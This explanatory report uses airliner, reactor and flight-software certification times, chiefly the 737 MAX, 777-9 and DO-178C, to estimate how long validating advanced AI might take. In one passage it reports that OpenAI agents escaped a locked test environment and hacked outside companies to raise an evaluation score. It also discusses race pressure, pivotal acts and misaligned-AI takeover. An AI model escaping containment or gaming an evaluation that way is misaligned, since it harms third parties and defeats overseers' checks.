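# Aircraft, Reactor and Medical Device Certification Times as a Guide to How Long AI Validation Might Take

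## Why certification times are compared with AI validation

Certification is a regulator's formal finding that a product meets the rules for its use. Airliners, nuclear reactors and many medical devices need this approval before anyone may sell or operate them, and getting it is slow. According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, certifying a new aircraft type can take five to nine years, and certifying a derivative of an approved type typically takes three to five. Some writers on AI safety look to such safety-critical engineering to help estimate how long it would take to check an advanced AI system well enough to trust it with an irreversible action, since nobody yet has experience to judge from.

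Engineers distinguish verification from validation, though outsiders often confuse them. Verification means checking that a system meets its written requirements. In NASA's systems engineering handbook, this means proving, by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration, that the product meets each "shall" statement. Validation means gathering enough evidence that a system will behave acceptably in real use to justify relying on it. NASA describes that use as "the intended purpose in the intended environment". A system can pass verification and still fail validation, because the requirements may be wrong or incomplete. For example, a braking system can meet every requirement written for a dry runway and still fail on a wet one that the requirements didn't cover. Regulators' rules are written requirements too, so how far a certificate shows that a system has been validated depends on how well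 the rules anticipate real use.

Developers in several industries present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles all use safety cases, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), but in 2024 it was unclear what one would look like for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) define the AI version as a structured rationale that the systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One argument they discuss is that a system is unable to cause one. That is probably the easiest argument to support, but it is not available to a developer who wants the system because it is powerful.

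Calendar time, the time elapsed from start to finish, also differs from hours of work, which people can do in parallel. A hundred reviewers may finish in a month what would take one reviewer eight years, but adding people does not shorten a test that has to run for a year.

### Checking time and a limited lead

The time validation takes matters most in strategies that assume a race. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a stark example in *AGI Ruin*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means an AI with a wide range of human-level abilities.) He expects that two years after the leading developer has a system capable of destroying the world, five other actors will have one too. He argues that the leader must therefore use its system for a "pivotal act", a single task large enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. His usual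 example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He doesn't recommend doing this, but uses it to show roughly how much power a pivotal act would require. He also argues that no system weak enough to be safe by default could perform such an act, and that a fatal error would leave nobody to try again.

Together, those premises mean that a developer who takes time to check its AI risks losing its lead. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a chat from September 2021, an anonymous participant summarized the problem as having a nearest competitor at most N years behind, with N below two, when aligning the AI (making it reliably pursue what its developers intend) takes longer than N years. Yudkowsky did not dispute the summary, and added that even if researchers found a way to align such a system, there would be "some minimum time-expense"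 in doing the work. Each month of validation uses up part of N, and a developer who runs out of time must either act on an AI it has not finished checking or let a less careful rival go first.

A lead can matter even without a pivotal act. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a 2026 plan for a responsible company that is between one and twelve months ahead. The company pauses once its AIs could automate AI research. It uses most of its lead for safety work and saves a little so that the AIs it then hands over to can also proceed carefully. The planners do not think this provides much assurance, and they call a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely result.

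How long a lead would last is disputed. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) contrasts the view that rivals erode an early advantage by imitating and investing with the possibility that AGI lets the leader make it permanent. If the leader's advantage sustained itself, a year of checking would hurt the leader far less than Yudkowsky's picture implies. Companies already feel the pressure, however. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced a pause in training. The title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to a situation in which everyone would gain by slowing down together, but anyone who slowed down alone would lose.

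### Forecasting from past cases

Nobody has validated an AI for a task of that size, so any figure for the time it would take is a forecast. One way to make the forecast is to look at how long, or how well, a set of past cases went. Such a set is called a reference class, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this approach the outside view. They found that people are too optimistic when they take the inside view, which here would mean listing the steps and adding up how long each should take.

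Kahneman's own example is a school textbook he was writing with a group in Israel. He asked each member to estimate privately when they would finish, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked a member who knew about curriculum projects how similar groups had fared. The man said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had taken less than seven years. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that the group carried on anyway, finished eight years later, and produced a curriculum that schools rarely used.

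Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure. The forecaster picks a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project within that distribution. With the usual methods, cost forecasts for rail projects were off by 44.7% on average, and forecasts for transport projects had not improved in 70 years of data. Flyvbjerg blames optimism and deliberate understatement by planners competing for approval and money. Both could distort a company's estimate of how long its own safety checks will take when a rival is a few months behind.

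The method is weakest for new technologies such as AI. Flyvbjerg concedes that a good reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view can miss outcomes without precedent. Choosing the class involves "both art and science" (*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, 2013). In an interview reproduced in *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman advised trying more than one class and thinking harder if they disagree, which is a reason to look at reactors and heart valves as well as aircraft. The distribution should also include failures, such as the 40% who gave up in the textbook story, but a list of approval times for certified products leaves out every design that never won approval.

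### Yudkowsky's 2017 claim

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, applied this kind of reasoning to AI. He wrote the article, published on Arbital, for readers who accepted that alignment was a real problem but doubted that it would add much development time. He compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One builds an aligned advanced AI, hurrying where it can but staying careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. The other builds an unaligned superintelligence and cuts every possible corner. He claims that, in the ordinary case, the careful project needs at least 50% more serial time or two more years, whichever is less. Serial time is the time taken by steps that must follow one another, so the claim is about calendar time, not hours of work.

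If the careless project takes T years, Yudkowsky's minimum for the extra time a careful version needs is T/2 or two years, whichever is smaller. A careful version of a three-year project would therefore take at least 4.5 years, and that of a ten-year project at least twelve. Once T exceeds four years, the minimum extra time shrinks as a share of T, reaching 20% for the ten-year project, so the claim is fairly modest for slow projects and demanding for quick ones. Even if the careful project needs only the minimum extra time, a careless rival that works at the same pace but starts a year later will finish first whenever T is more than two years.

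His support for the figure is a list of properties, any one of which, to the best of his knowledge, normally adds 50% or more to development time when the demand for it is strong:

- safety of any kind;
- robust behaviour in new, one-shot situations that nobody can test in advance;
- robust behaviour under strong forces;
- reliable avoidance of a single catastrophic failure;
- resilience when strong optimization pressure pushes the system into unusual paths of execution;
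- conformity to complicated details of what the user wants.

An aligned AGI would need most of these at once. He says in a side comment that it would be unusually lucky for a system that needed even two of them to come in under 50%.

The analogies are meant to make this familiar. A space probe that no one can correct after launch needs extraordinary checking beforehand. The simplest working rocket has to survive forces that the simplest working aeroplane never meets, and rockets would be far cheaper if explosions did not matter. Hospital equipment gets extra testing so that it does not kill the patient. He thinks a nuclear plant that usually does not melt down is harder to build than a coal plant, even without a regulator. He also notes that NASA has written almost bug-free code for some projects, at a hundred times the usual cost per line.

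Yudkowsky cites no certification times and no data on how long paired projects took, and he puts a question mark after his suggestion that Soviet experience might confirm the nuclear case. The NASA figure is a cost, which may not translate into calendar time. Still, 50% is a low bar for most of the examples, and it would probably not surprise an experienced engineer. The bigger weakness is that the claim could be entirely right and still not show how long validation takes. Several of his reasons for the extra time concern building the system: additional modules, a longer process of shaping its behaviour, and quick solutions that the careful team has to forgo. Only the longer test phases and longer chains of approval are clearly part of checking it.

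The standard of success also differs. No regulator would certify an airliner with only a 25% chance of being safe, so the years an airliner spends in certification may produce much more confidence than Yudkowsky's careful project requires. More recent writers, including Ryan Greenblatt in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short*, set a higher standard.

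Yudkowsky offered a second reference class, AI research itself, where problems have often turned out harder than expected. His example is computer vision, which was once assigned to two undergraduates as a summer project. By 2021 the evidence from this class was mixed. His colleague Nate Soares, quoted in the published version of the 2021 discussion, observed that AI could now do image recognition, Go and most of the other things people had cited fifteen years earlier as beyond it. Those were advances in capability, so they do not refute Yudkowsky's claim that alignment does not come automatically with capability. They do, however, make "AI problems are hard" a poor basis for predicting dates.

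A broader objection is that the analogies may not fit. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, reuses three of Yudkowsky's 2017 analogies: space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. In his review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) warns that historical analogies risk mistaken parallels, especially for a technology with no clear precedent. He also doubts that there is a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first AI strong enough to be a point of no return. This doubt matters for the space probe analogy in particular, because if each generation of AI differs only a little from the last, developers can learn from the earlier ones in use, which is much closer to how airliners improve than to a single launch.

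### What an approval time contains

Kraus's doubt leads to three features that the comparison depends on. The first is stable designs. When a manufacturer changes a product only a little, the record of the old version is evidence about the new one. The sociologist John Downer, who calls this design stability, argues that confidence in airliners depends heavily on it. The second is physical models, the equations that let an engineer calculate how a wing or a reactor core will behave in conditions that nobody has tested. The third is operating history, the record of how a design has performed in real service. Present AI systems look weak on physical models at least. Training produces an AI system's behaviour by adjusting billions of numbers, and as Kraus notes, nobody can read those numbers the way an engineer reads ordinary code.

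Certified products do not fully have all three either. Operating history is evidence about a particular design in a particular setting, and changing either one weakens that evidence. For example, NASA tells its engineers not to rely on the "pedigree" of a part they reuse in a different system. The part has to pass verification and validation again for its new use.

A more practical difficulty is that the total certification time combines gathering evidence with the regulator's review and with rework on whatever turned out to be wrong. The FAA's *How it Works* describes aircraft certification as a seven-phase process shared between manufacturer and regulator. It opens with a briefing to familiarise the regulator with the proposed aircraft, and along the way the applicant learns which standards it must meet and corrects any deficiencies. Yudkowsky similarly separated the real premium on safety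 from the "bureaucratic" one when he wrote about hospital equipment.

These parts of certification time carry over to AI differently. More or faster reviewers might shorten a review considerably, but they would not shorten a test that has to run for a set time. Time spent on rework depends on how many faults the first design had, so a forecaster would need to estimate how many an AI will have before using the figure. Two products can take equally long to win approval for different reasons, so forecasters need to break each total into its parts before using it to predict how long AI validation will take.

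## The Boeing 737 MAX and 777-9: how airliner certification spends its years

We break down airliner certification times first because manufacturers and regulators publish much of the schedule. An aviation regulator approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate, or an amended one if the aircraft is a derivative of an approved design. The Boeing 737 MAX and 777-9 are derivatives, so the FAA's figure of three to five years should apply to them, rather than its five to nine years for a new type. Certifying the first MAX took slightly over five years, and two of the aircraft then crashed because of a fault the process had missed. Boeing applied to certify the 777-9 almost thirteen years ago and still had no certificate for it in late November 2026.

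### From application to certificate

After the opening briefing, the manufacturer applies for a certificate. It then settles the certification basis with the regulator, which is the list of rules the design has to meet. In a derivative, unchanged parts can usually stay under the rules that applied to the older model. The 737 was first approved in 1967, so Boeing could certify much of the MAX under older rules than a new design would have faced.

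The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) starts from the rules in force on the date of application. According to EASA's *Aircraft certification*, the maker of a large aircraft has five years to finish under the agreed rules, and the agency may extend this. The five years limit how long the rules stay frozen and are not an estimate of how long it takes to gather the evidence. US rules contain a similar limit, after which the manufacturer must apply again or accept later rules.

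When an aircraft has a new feature that existing rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions, extra rules meant to make the aircraft as safe as the ordinary standards would. The 777-9 needed some for its wingtips, which fold upward on the ground so that the aircraft fits existing airport gates. For example, the crew must get more than one warning if the tips are not locked in position before take-off. These conditions took effect in June 2018, at least three years after Boeing applied (FAA, *Special Conditions*). In 2025 the FAA was still amending another set, on flying without normal electrical power (U.S. Department of Transportation, *Special Conditions*). Few existing rules cover AI, so a developer would have to start at this step for almost everything.

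The manufacturer next draws up certification plans, which propose how it will show compliance with each rule, whether by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. The FAA decides whether each method is technically sound, so the two sides agree on what will count as enough evidence before anyone has seen the results. A mistake at this stage is hard to notice later because everyone then works to the plan.

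Then the manufacturer carries out the plan, and EASA describes this phase as the longest. Inspectors check that each test aircraft matches its drawings, and a Type Inspection Authorization allows FAA pilots to begin the flights that count towards the certificate. A manufacturer may fly for years before it gets this authorization. Those flights help it find faults, but mostly do not count towards the certificate.

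Function and reliability testing is one of the few tests with a fixed length. Crews fly the aircraft through what Boeing's *Seventh 777-9 completes first flight* (2026) describes as routine operations in a variety of conditions. It is probably the part of certification closest to validation. US rules require at least 150 hours of it, or at least 300 if the engine type is new, and 300 hours is less than two weeks of continuous flying.

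Fatigue testing takes much longer. A rig repeatedly bends and pressurises a complete airframe to reproduce years of flights. Under US rules an airliner may enter service while the test continues, as long as no aircraft makes more than half as many flights as the rig has simulated. The 777-9 rig has passed one full design lifetime, according to Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026). The arrangement works because wear builds up gradually, and the airframe in the rig always has more of it than any aircraft carrying passengers. A developer could use the same approach for an AI that takes on more work gradually, but not for a single irreversible action.

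The FAA has a little over 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists to oversee nearly all US civil aircraft, engines and propellers, so it delegates much of the checking. The manufacturer's own employees make many of the findings that a design meets a rule, working in a unit that the FAA authorises to act on its behalf. The FAA denies that this amounts to self-certification and says it stays directly involved with novel features. Delegation saves calendar time because many more people can check at once, and the manufacturer's engineers often know the design best. But these engineers are also judging their employer's product. Since September 2022 the FAA has required companies with this authority to report and investigate any allegation that someone interfered with the delegated work.

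Finally, an FAA board confirms that the manufacturer has met every requirement, and the agency issues the certificate, which means that the design complies with the applicable standards.

### Load tests and physical models

Manufacturers can rely on analysis for much of this work because engineers have good equations for how structures behave. The rules require the structure to bear limit load, the greatest load an aircraft should ever meet in service, for instance in a violent gust, without harmful permanent bending. It must also bear ultimate load, which is 1.5 times limit load, for three seconds without failing. Engineers calculate the stresses throughout the airframe for many gusts and manoeuvres. They then put one complete airframe in a rig and apply extreme loads to prove its strength and check their calculations.

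Airbus load-tested the A380's wing in February 2006. Its engineers had calculated that the wing would hold at 1.5 times limit load, but it broke at 1.45, about 3% short. Boeing tested the 777X, the family that includes the 777-9, in September 2019. The fuselage tore open behind the wing at about 1.48 times limit load, roughly 1% short. In the original 777's test in 1995, the wing held until 1.54 times limit load.

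Strictly speaking, the A380 and the 777X both failed the test, but each failure caused far less delay than starting again would have. Airbus added about 30 kg of reinforcement to the wing, and EASA certified the aircraft that December, ten months after the test. Boeing also strengthened the part that had given way, and journalists at the time expected the company to prove the repair by analysis, without breaking a second airframe.

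An error of 1% to 3%, at loads well above any the aircraft should meet, is small enough for engineers to trust the model in the many cases that nobody tests. This saves a great deal of time, because without such a model a manufacturer would have to break an airframe for every important combination of weight, speed and gust. The model was not right about everything. On the 777X, its figure for the whole structure was nearly right, but the engineers had judged the place that tore to be strong enough.

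Engineers have no equation that good for predicting what a pilot will do when several warnings go off at once, and the certification of the 737 MAX depended on such a prediction.

### MCAS and the two crashes

Boeing applied to certify the MAX in January 2012, and the FAA finished in March 2017. The new engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat higher and farther forward. When the nose pointed steeply upward, the engines produced lift, which made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow. To meet this handling requirement, Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

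The MCAS software read the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down for no reason, and do so again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.

In a system safety assessment, the manufacturer rates each failure by the harm it could do, and worse ratings require stricter precautions. A failure that could destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable, which in practice means less than once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may be able to cause it. Boeing accepted a single sensor for MCAS because it rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below that. It assumed that pilots would recognise the activation as a runaway stabiliser, a failure they already trained for, and counter it within about four seconds.

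Boeing had early evidence against this assumption. Investigators for the US House of Representatives later found that in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and had considered the result catastrophic. The company's simulator checks were also too easy. The US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in 2019 that they reproduced the movement of the tail but not the sensor failure that could set it off. In a real aircraft with a bad sensor, the pilot would also face a shaking control column and warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed.

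Late in the process, in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds after flight tests and increased how far it could move the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA notes that its experts flight-tested the control system, including MCAS. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff had known about the change. But Boeing had not sent the agency certification documents detailing it, and key FAA certification engineers were unaware of it.

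Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a false sensor reading had set off MCAS. The Lion Air aircraft had suffered the same fault on its previous flight. That crew cut the power to the tail's motor, reportedly at the suggestion of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely. Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond therefore held for some crews, but not nearly reliably enough to make the aircraft safe.

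Regulators grounded the MAX for about 20 months. When the FAA let it fly again in November 2020, MCAS compared both sensors and could act only once per event, and pilots had to use a simulator to practise for a failure.

The safety assessment failed, in particular its assumption about pilots. Boeing's rating of the danger determined how much attention MCAS received afterwards. Five years of checking did not expose the mistake because almost nothing in the plan was likely to expose it. A simulator session with a failed sensor might have exposed it in an afternoon, while a sixth year on the same plan might not have. This is an awkward case for using certification times as a guide to AI, since it suggests that the number of years spent is a weak indicator of how much confidence was gained.

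The fault was also slow to show up in service, where airlines flew the MAX for about 17 months before the first crash. Shortly afterwards, the FAA estimated that there could be about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A fault that causes so few crashes in so many flights is very unlikely to turn up by chance in a test programme of a few thousand hours, so somebody has to think of it first and look for it.

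### The MAX 7 and the MAX 10

The MAX 8 was the first MAX to win approval. Boeing was still certifying the smaller MAX 7 and the larger MAX 10 when the crashes happened. Both took far longer to certify than the MAX 8. An observer in 2018 would probably have expected them to take less time, because they share most of their design with the MAX 8.

| Aircraft | Start of the process | First flight | FAA approval | First flight to approval |
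|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX 8 | January 2012 (application) | January 2016 | March 2017 | 1 year 1 month |
| 737 MAX 7 | "almost a decade" of FAA review | March 2018 | 3 August 2026 | 8 years 4 months |
| 737 MAX 10 | June 2017 (Boeing launches the model) | June 2021 | 20 October 2026 | 5 years 4 months |
| 777-9 | December 2013 (earliest application date) | January 2020 | None by late November 2026 | 6 years 10 months so far |

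The FAA (2026) used the phrase "almost a decade" in a statement it issued when it approved the MAX 7. AFM.aero dates the start of the certification programme to 2018, the year of the aircraft's first flight, which would mean certification took about eight years.

Testing accounts for little of this time. By July 2026 the MAX 7 had made 441 test flights totaling 686 hours, plus 349 hours of ground tests. That is about four weeks of flying, spread over more than eight years at roughly one flight a week. The MAX 10 had flown about 2,060 hours on 972 flights, or about one flight every two days. Crews cannot fly a test aircraft around the clock, and engineers need time between flights to study the data and change the equipment. But the MAX 8 went from first flight to certificate in thirteen months, so physical tests cannot explain most of the extra time the MAX 7 and MAX 10 have taken.

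Redesign accounted for a large part of the difference. Boeing found that the engine anti-ice system, which heats the engine inlet, could overheat in rare conditions and damage the surrounding structure. Aviation A2Z (2026) reported that the company first disclosed the problem in 2023 and had finished testing a new design by the end of May 2026, so the redesign took roughly three years. Boeing had tried to avoid the wait by asking the FAA for a temporary exemption for the MAX 7. It withdrew the request in January 2024, a few weeks after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight.

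The MAX 8 and MAX 9 had the same anti-ice system, and the FAA had certified both without anyone noticing the fault. AFM.aero says that Boeing discovered it while flight testing a derivative, by which time airlines had been using the system for years. The fault had not caused a crash. The FAA told airlines to have pilots use the system only when they encountered or expected icing conditions, and Boeing will refit the aircraft already in service. The five-year certification of the MAX had therefore missed at least two serious faults, this one and another that came to light in accidents.

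New legal requirements also added time. Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. In direct response to MCAS, the Act bars the FAA from delegating a finding on a critical system until the agency has checked the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. The FAA says it did or directly reviewed significant work on the MAX 7's flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts. AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026) reports that the new requirements significantly prolonged the process.

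The Act also barred the FAA from certifying any airliner after December 2022 without a modern crew-alerting system, which the 737 lacked. Congress lifted the deadline for the two MAX versions still awaiting certification just before it would have blocked them. In exchange, it required safety improvements, including a better way of measuring angle of attack, which Boeing must also fit to older MAX aircraft within three years of the MAX 10's approval. CAPA's *Boeing receives FAA certification for 737 MAX 7* (2026) lists changes to the flight-control software, crew alerts and anti-ice system that the FAA required under the Act and on the advice of accident investigators.

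Documents took up most of the last few months. By mid-July 2026, Boeing had completed the MAX 7's certification flights and 98% of the MAX 10's. It described the heavy lift for the MAX 10 as system safety assessments and development assurance reviews, which examine whether engineers worked in a way that should have caught their mistakes. Airborne software has its own similar discipline. The MAX 10 received its certificate three months later.

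The MAX 7's eight years can be divided only roughly, because the anti-ice redesign overlapped with work on the new legal requirements. About one year of ordinary testing came before the grounding. The grounding then took up 20 months, during which Boeing and the FAA were busy with the aircraft already in service. Safety assessments under the new law dominated the next two to three years, and in the final three years or so Boeing also had to redesign the anti-ice system. Only the first year resembles what people usually imagine as checking a finished product.

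Much of the rest was still useful. Congress demanded reviews of pilot behaviour that the MAX 8 should have had in its original certification. An AI developer that leaves such work out of its plan may save time at first but have to do it after an accident, if the accident allows a second attempt.

### The 777-9

The 777-9 is a better test of how long certifying a derivative can take when it has had no crash of its own. An early FAA notice gives Boeing's application date as 6 December 2013, the FAA's wingtip conditions give 12 May 2015, and a later FAA notice gives 30 September 2018. The date probably changed because applications have a five-year limit, and a manufacturer that overruns it must either apply again or move to a later set of rules. The process has taken almost thirteen years from the first date and just over eight from the last, so a forecaster who relied on only one of these documents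 could be wrong by nearly five years.

Boeing spent the first six years designing and building the 777-9. It had aimed to have the aircraft in airline service in 2020, but a durability problem in its GE9X engine delayed the first flight to January of that year.

The FAA did not authorise the first certification flights until July 2024, four and a half years later. In May 2021 it had told Boeing in a letter that the aircraft was not ready, citing gaps in the technical data and an incident in December 2020 in which the nose pitched without any command from the pilots. Demand for large aircraft also collapsed during the pandemic, which gave Boeing less reason to hurry. The calendar total includes these years, but Boeing did much of the flying in them to look for faults in its own design. AI developers also look for faults in their own systems, and they usually count that work as development.

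Within weeks of starting certification flights, Boeing found a broken part in the structure that holds the engine to the wing and grounded the test fleet. It redesigned the part and resumed flying in early 2025. According to Reuters' *Boeing gets nod to start next phase of 777X certification trials* (2025), the FAA cleared Boeing that November to begin the third of five major phases of certification testing. AeroXplorer's *When Will the Boeing 777X Enter Service?* reported that Boeing suspended flights again later that month to investigate an engine problem. By July 2026 the test fleet had flown more than 4,800 hours, over twice as many as the MAX 10, but had completed only half of the planned certification testing.

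The FAA certified the 777-9's engine, the GE9X, in 2020, but in February 2026 its maker, GE Aerospace, disclosed a possible durability problem with a seal between the engine's front and rear sections. Tests confirmed that the seal wore out sooner than GE had expected. By September GE had redesigned the seal and expected the FAA to certify it within months, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Boeing could keep flying its test aircraft with the old seal while GE redesigned it, and GE's finance chief was confident that the redesign would not delay the aircraft. But that month Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, blamed the engine's outstanding approval for further delay, according to *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X*.

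Boeing also has to complete the function and reliability flights and win approval for long ocean crossings on two engines. In October 2026 it still expected to deliver the first 777-9 in 2027, according to Airways' *Boeing Reports US$697m Q3 Commercial Operating Loss as Group Generates Cash*. Emirates does not expect its first until the end of that year, according to *Emirates erwartet erste 777X erst Ende 2027 und entscheidet bald über 787*. In late November Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* described certification as heading for another delay.

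Under the FAA's range of three to five years, counted from December 2013, the 777-9 would have been certified by the end of 2018. The range may well be fair for a typical derivative, but the 777-9 has overrun its upper end by almost eight years, mostly because of faults that Boeing and GE discovered during the process. The 777-9 is the longest of these four cases, but a list of completed certifications would omit it.

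## Flight software under DO-178C

The standard DO-178C is an older, software counterpart to the development assurance reviews that filled the MAX 10's last months. Developers use it to show that they built and checked airborne software with rigour that matches the harm its failure could do. Software is probably the part of an airliner that most resembles an AI model. It doesn't wear out, so its failures come from mistakes in its design. Engineers can test a wing at a few points and calculate what happens in between, but they can't do this with software, because a slightly different input can send a program down a completely different path.

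RTCA, a US body that writes aviation standards through volunteer industry committees, issued DO-178C in 2011. The FAA accepts the standard as one way to meet its rules. Rushby's 2015 report for SRI International, a research institute, traces the series back to the late 1970s. Until then, engineers tested software statistically, as they did mechanical parts. Programs then grew complex enough that design errors became a concern, and the first DO-178 appeared in 1982.

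### Software levels and objectives

The harm ratings in the manufacturer's system safety assessment also determine how strictly developers must check the software. SAE International's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes five categories of harm, from catastrophic to no effect on safety, which correspond to software levels A to E. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) gives the totals for levels A to D. Level E has no objectives.

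| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No structural requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No structural requirement |

An objective is something the developer has to show, for example that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. The standard suggests activities for showing it, but developers may substitute their own if the regulator agrees.

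The biggest step is from Level D to Level C. At Level D, the developer mainly shows that the software's overall requirements reflect what the aircraft needs, and that the finished program meets them. At Level C, the developer must also justify the steps in between, including the detailed requirements, the architecture and the source code. Level A has only nine more objectives than Level C, but it demands much more independence, meaning that someone other than an item's developer must check it. In *Explicate ’78*, written for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the standard's implicit argument. They found that levels A and B differ only in confidence, as both require the same properties in the software but a Level A developer must be surer of them.

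Much of the evidence consists of links between documents. Developers trace each requirement for the aircraft system down to the software's requirements, then to the code and the tests. Tracing reveals requirements that no code implements, as well as code that serves no requirement and may do something nobody intended. Reviewers check that the requirements are accurate and don't contradict each other. FAA staff review the work at several stages during development, so a developer can't easily leave the evidence until the end.

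All of this depends on the earlier safety assessment. If the manufacturer underrates the harm, the developer will do too little checking and still comply. A "major" rating, such as Boeing gave MCAS, would by itself require only Level C. Holloway and Graydon also point out that developers who follow the standard may correctly implement bad requirements. In this report's terms, DO-178C covers verification and leaves most of validation to other people.

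Nobody has fully explained why DO-178C's objectives work. Holloway and Graydon often found no stated reason why a particular set of objectives should be enough. Members of the committee that wrote the standard agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they agreed much less on the reasons, and least of all on why an objective belonged to one level and not another. This makes the standard hard to adapt to AI, because an engineer replacing an objective that makes no sense for a neural network first has to know what it was for.

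### Structural coverage

Developers write tests from the requirements. They then use structural coverage analysis to measure which parts of the code those tests ran. If some code didn't run, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there.

For Level A, the measure is modified condition/decision coverage, usually shortened to MC/DC. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program should act when "A and (B or C)" is true. Each of the three conditions can be true or false, so there are eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

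| Test | A | B | C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | True |
| 2 | False | True | False | False |
| 3 | True | False | False | False |
| 4 | True | False | True | True |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The outcome changes within each pair. The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations but can need as few as eleven tests.

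The weaker measure for Level B needs only one test for each outcome, for example one with all three conditions true and one with all three false. If a programmer had typed "and" where the requirement said "or", both of those tests would still pass, whereas tests 1 and 4 in the table would fail. But if the programmer had left out C, MC/DC wouldn't reveal the omission, because it covers only conditions that are in the code. A test written from the requirement would have to catch it. If the requirement also omitted C, neither method would reveal the error.

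According to Holloway, in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, the committee behind the previous edition wanted developers to explore all the logic in Level A software but accepted that this was impractical. As a compromise, it adopted modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), an idea from hardware testing that three aircraft programmes had already tried on software. Tests for an AI model would need a similar shortcut, but a neural network has few written decisions to analyse in this way.

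### Cost, schedule and changes

There is little evidence on what each level costs. Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, report an industry survey in which many developers called MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant. They blamed some of the difficulty on a lack of published guidance, and in 2001 they published *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* with co-authors from Boeing and the FAA. *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) describes safety-critical software as having much higher costs, longer times to market and slower innovation than ordinary commercial software, but gives no figures. Holloway and Graydon mention reports that the effort needed to win approval varies, and suggest that some of the variation is because assessors differ in how much proof they want.

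The number of objectives at each level is a poor guide to how long certification takes. Level A has less than 3% more objectives than Level B, but one of the additions is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), and independent checks need extra people. Forecasters therefore can't use the standard to work out how many months each level takes, let alone apply that figure to AI.

Changing the code means repeating some of the verification. Engineers can use traceability to find which requirements and tests a change affects, and redo only the work related to those. Regulators who rely on statistical testing may be stricter. Littlewood and Strigini describe a conservative rule in the UK nuclear industry that treats a program with any change as a new one that must demonstrate its reliability from scratch.

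*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) showed that starting from scratch is not always the most cautious approach a regulator could take. Its example came from software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The owner wanted to show with 99% confidence that the software would fail on fewer than one demand in a thousand, where a demand is a situation that requires a shutdown. Littlewood and Wright calculated that the software would have to handle 4,602 simulated demands in a row without failing.

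If the software fails on the 1,000th demand and engineers fix the fault, repeating the original test would ignore the evidence that the software had a fault. Littlewood and Wright's method instead requires 5,635 further demands without failure. That figure rises to 6,634 if the failure comes on the first demand and falls to 2,033 if it comes on the last, because the method takes into account the successful demands before the failure. The method does not count the fix as an improvement, but it does assume that the fix did not introduce a worse fault. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that the worst-case probability of handling future demands correctly can be zero, even for software that has handled most past demands correctly.

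AI developers often respond to bad behaviour by training the model further. That can change billions of parameters at once, and none of them are traced to requirements, so it is hard to argue that only a few tests need repeating.

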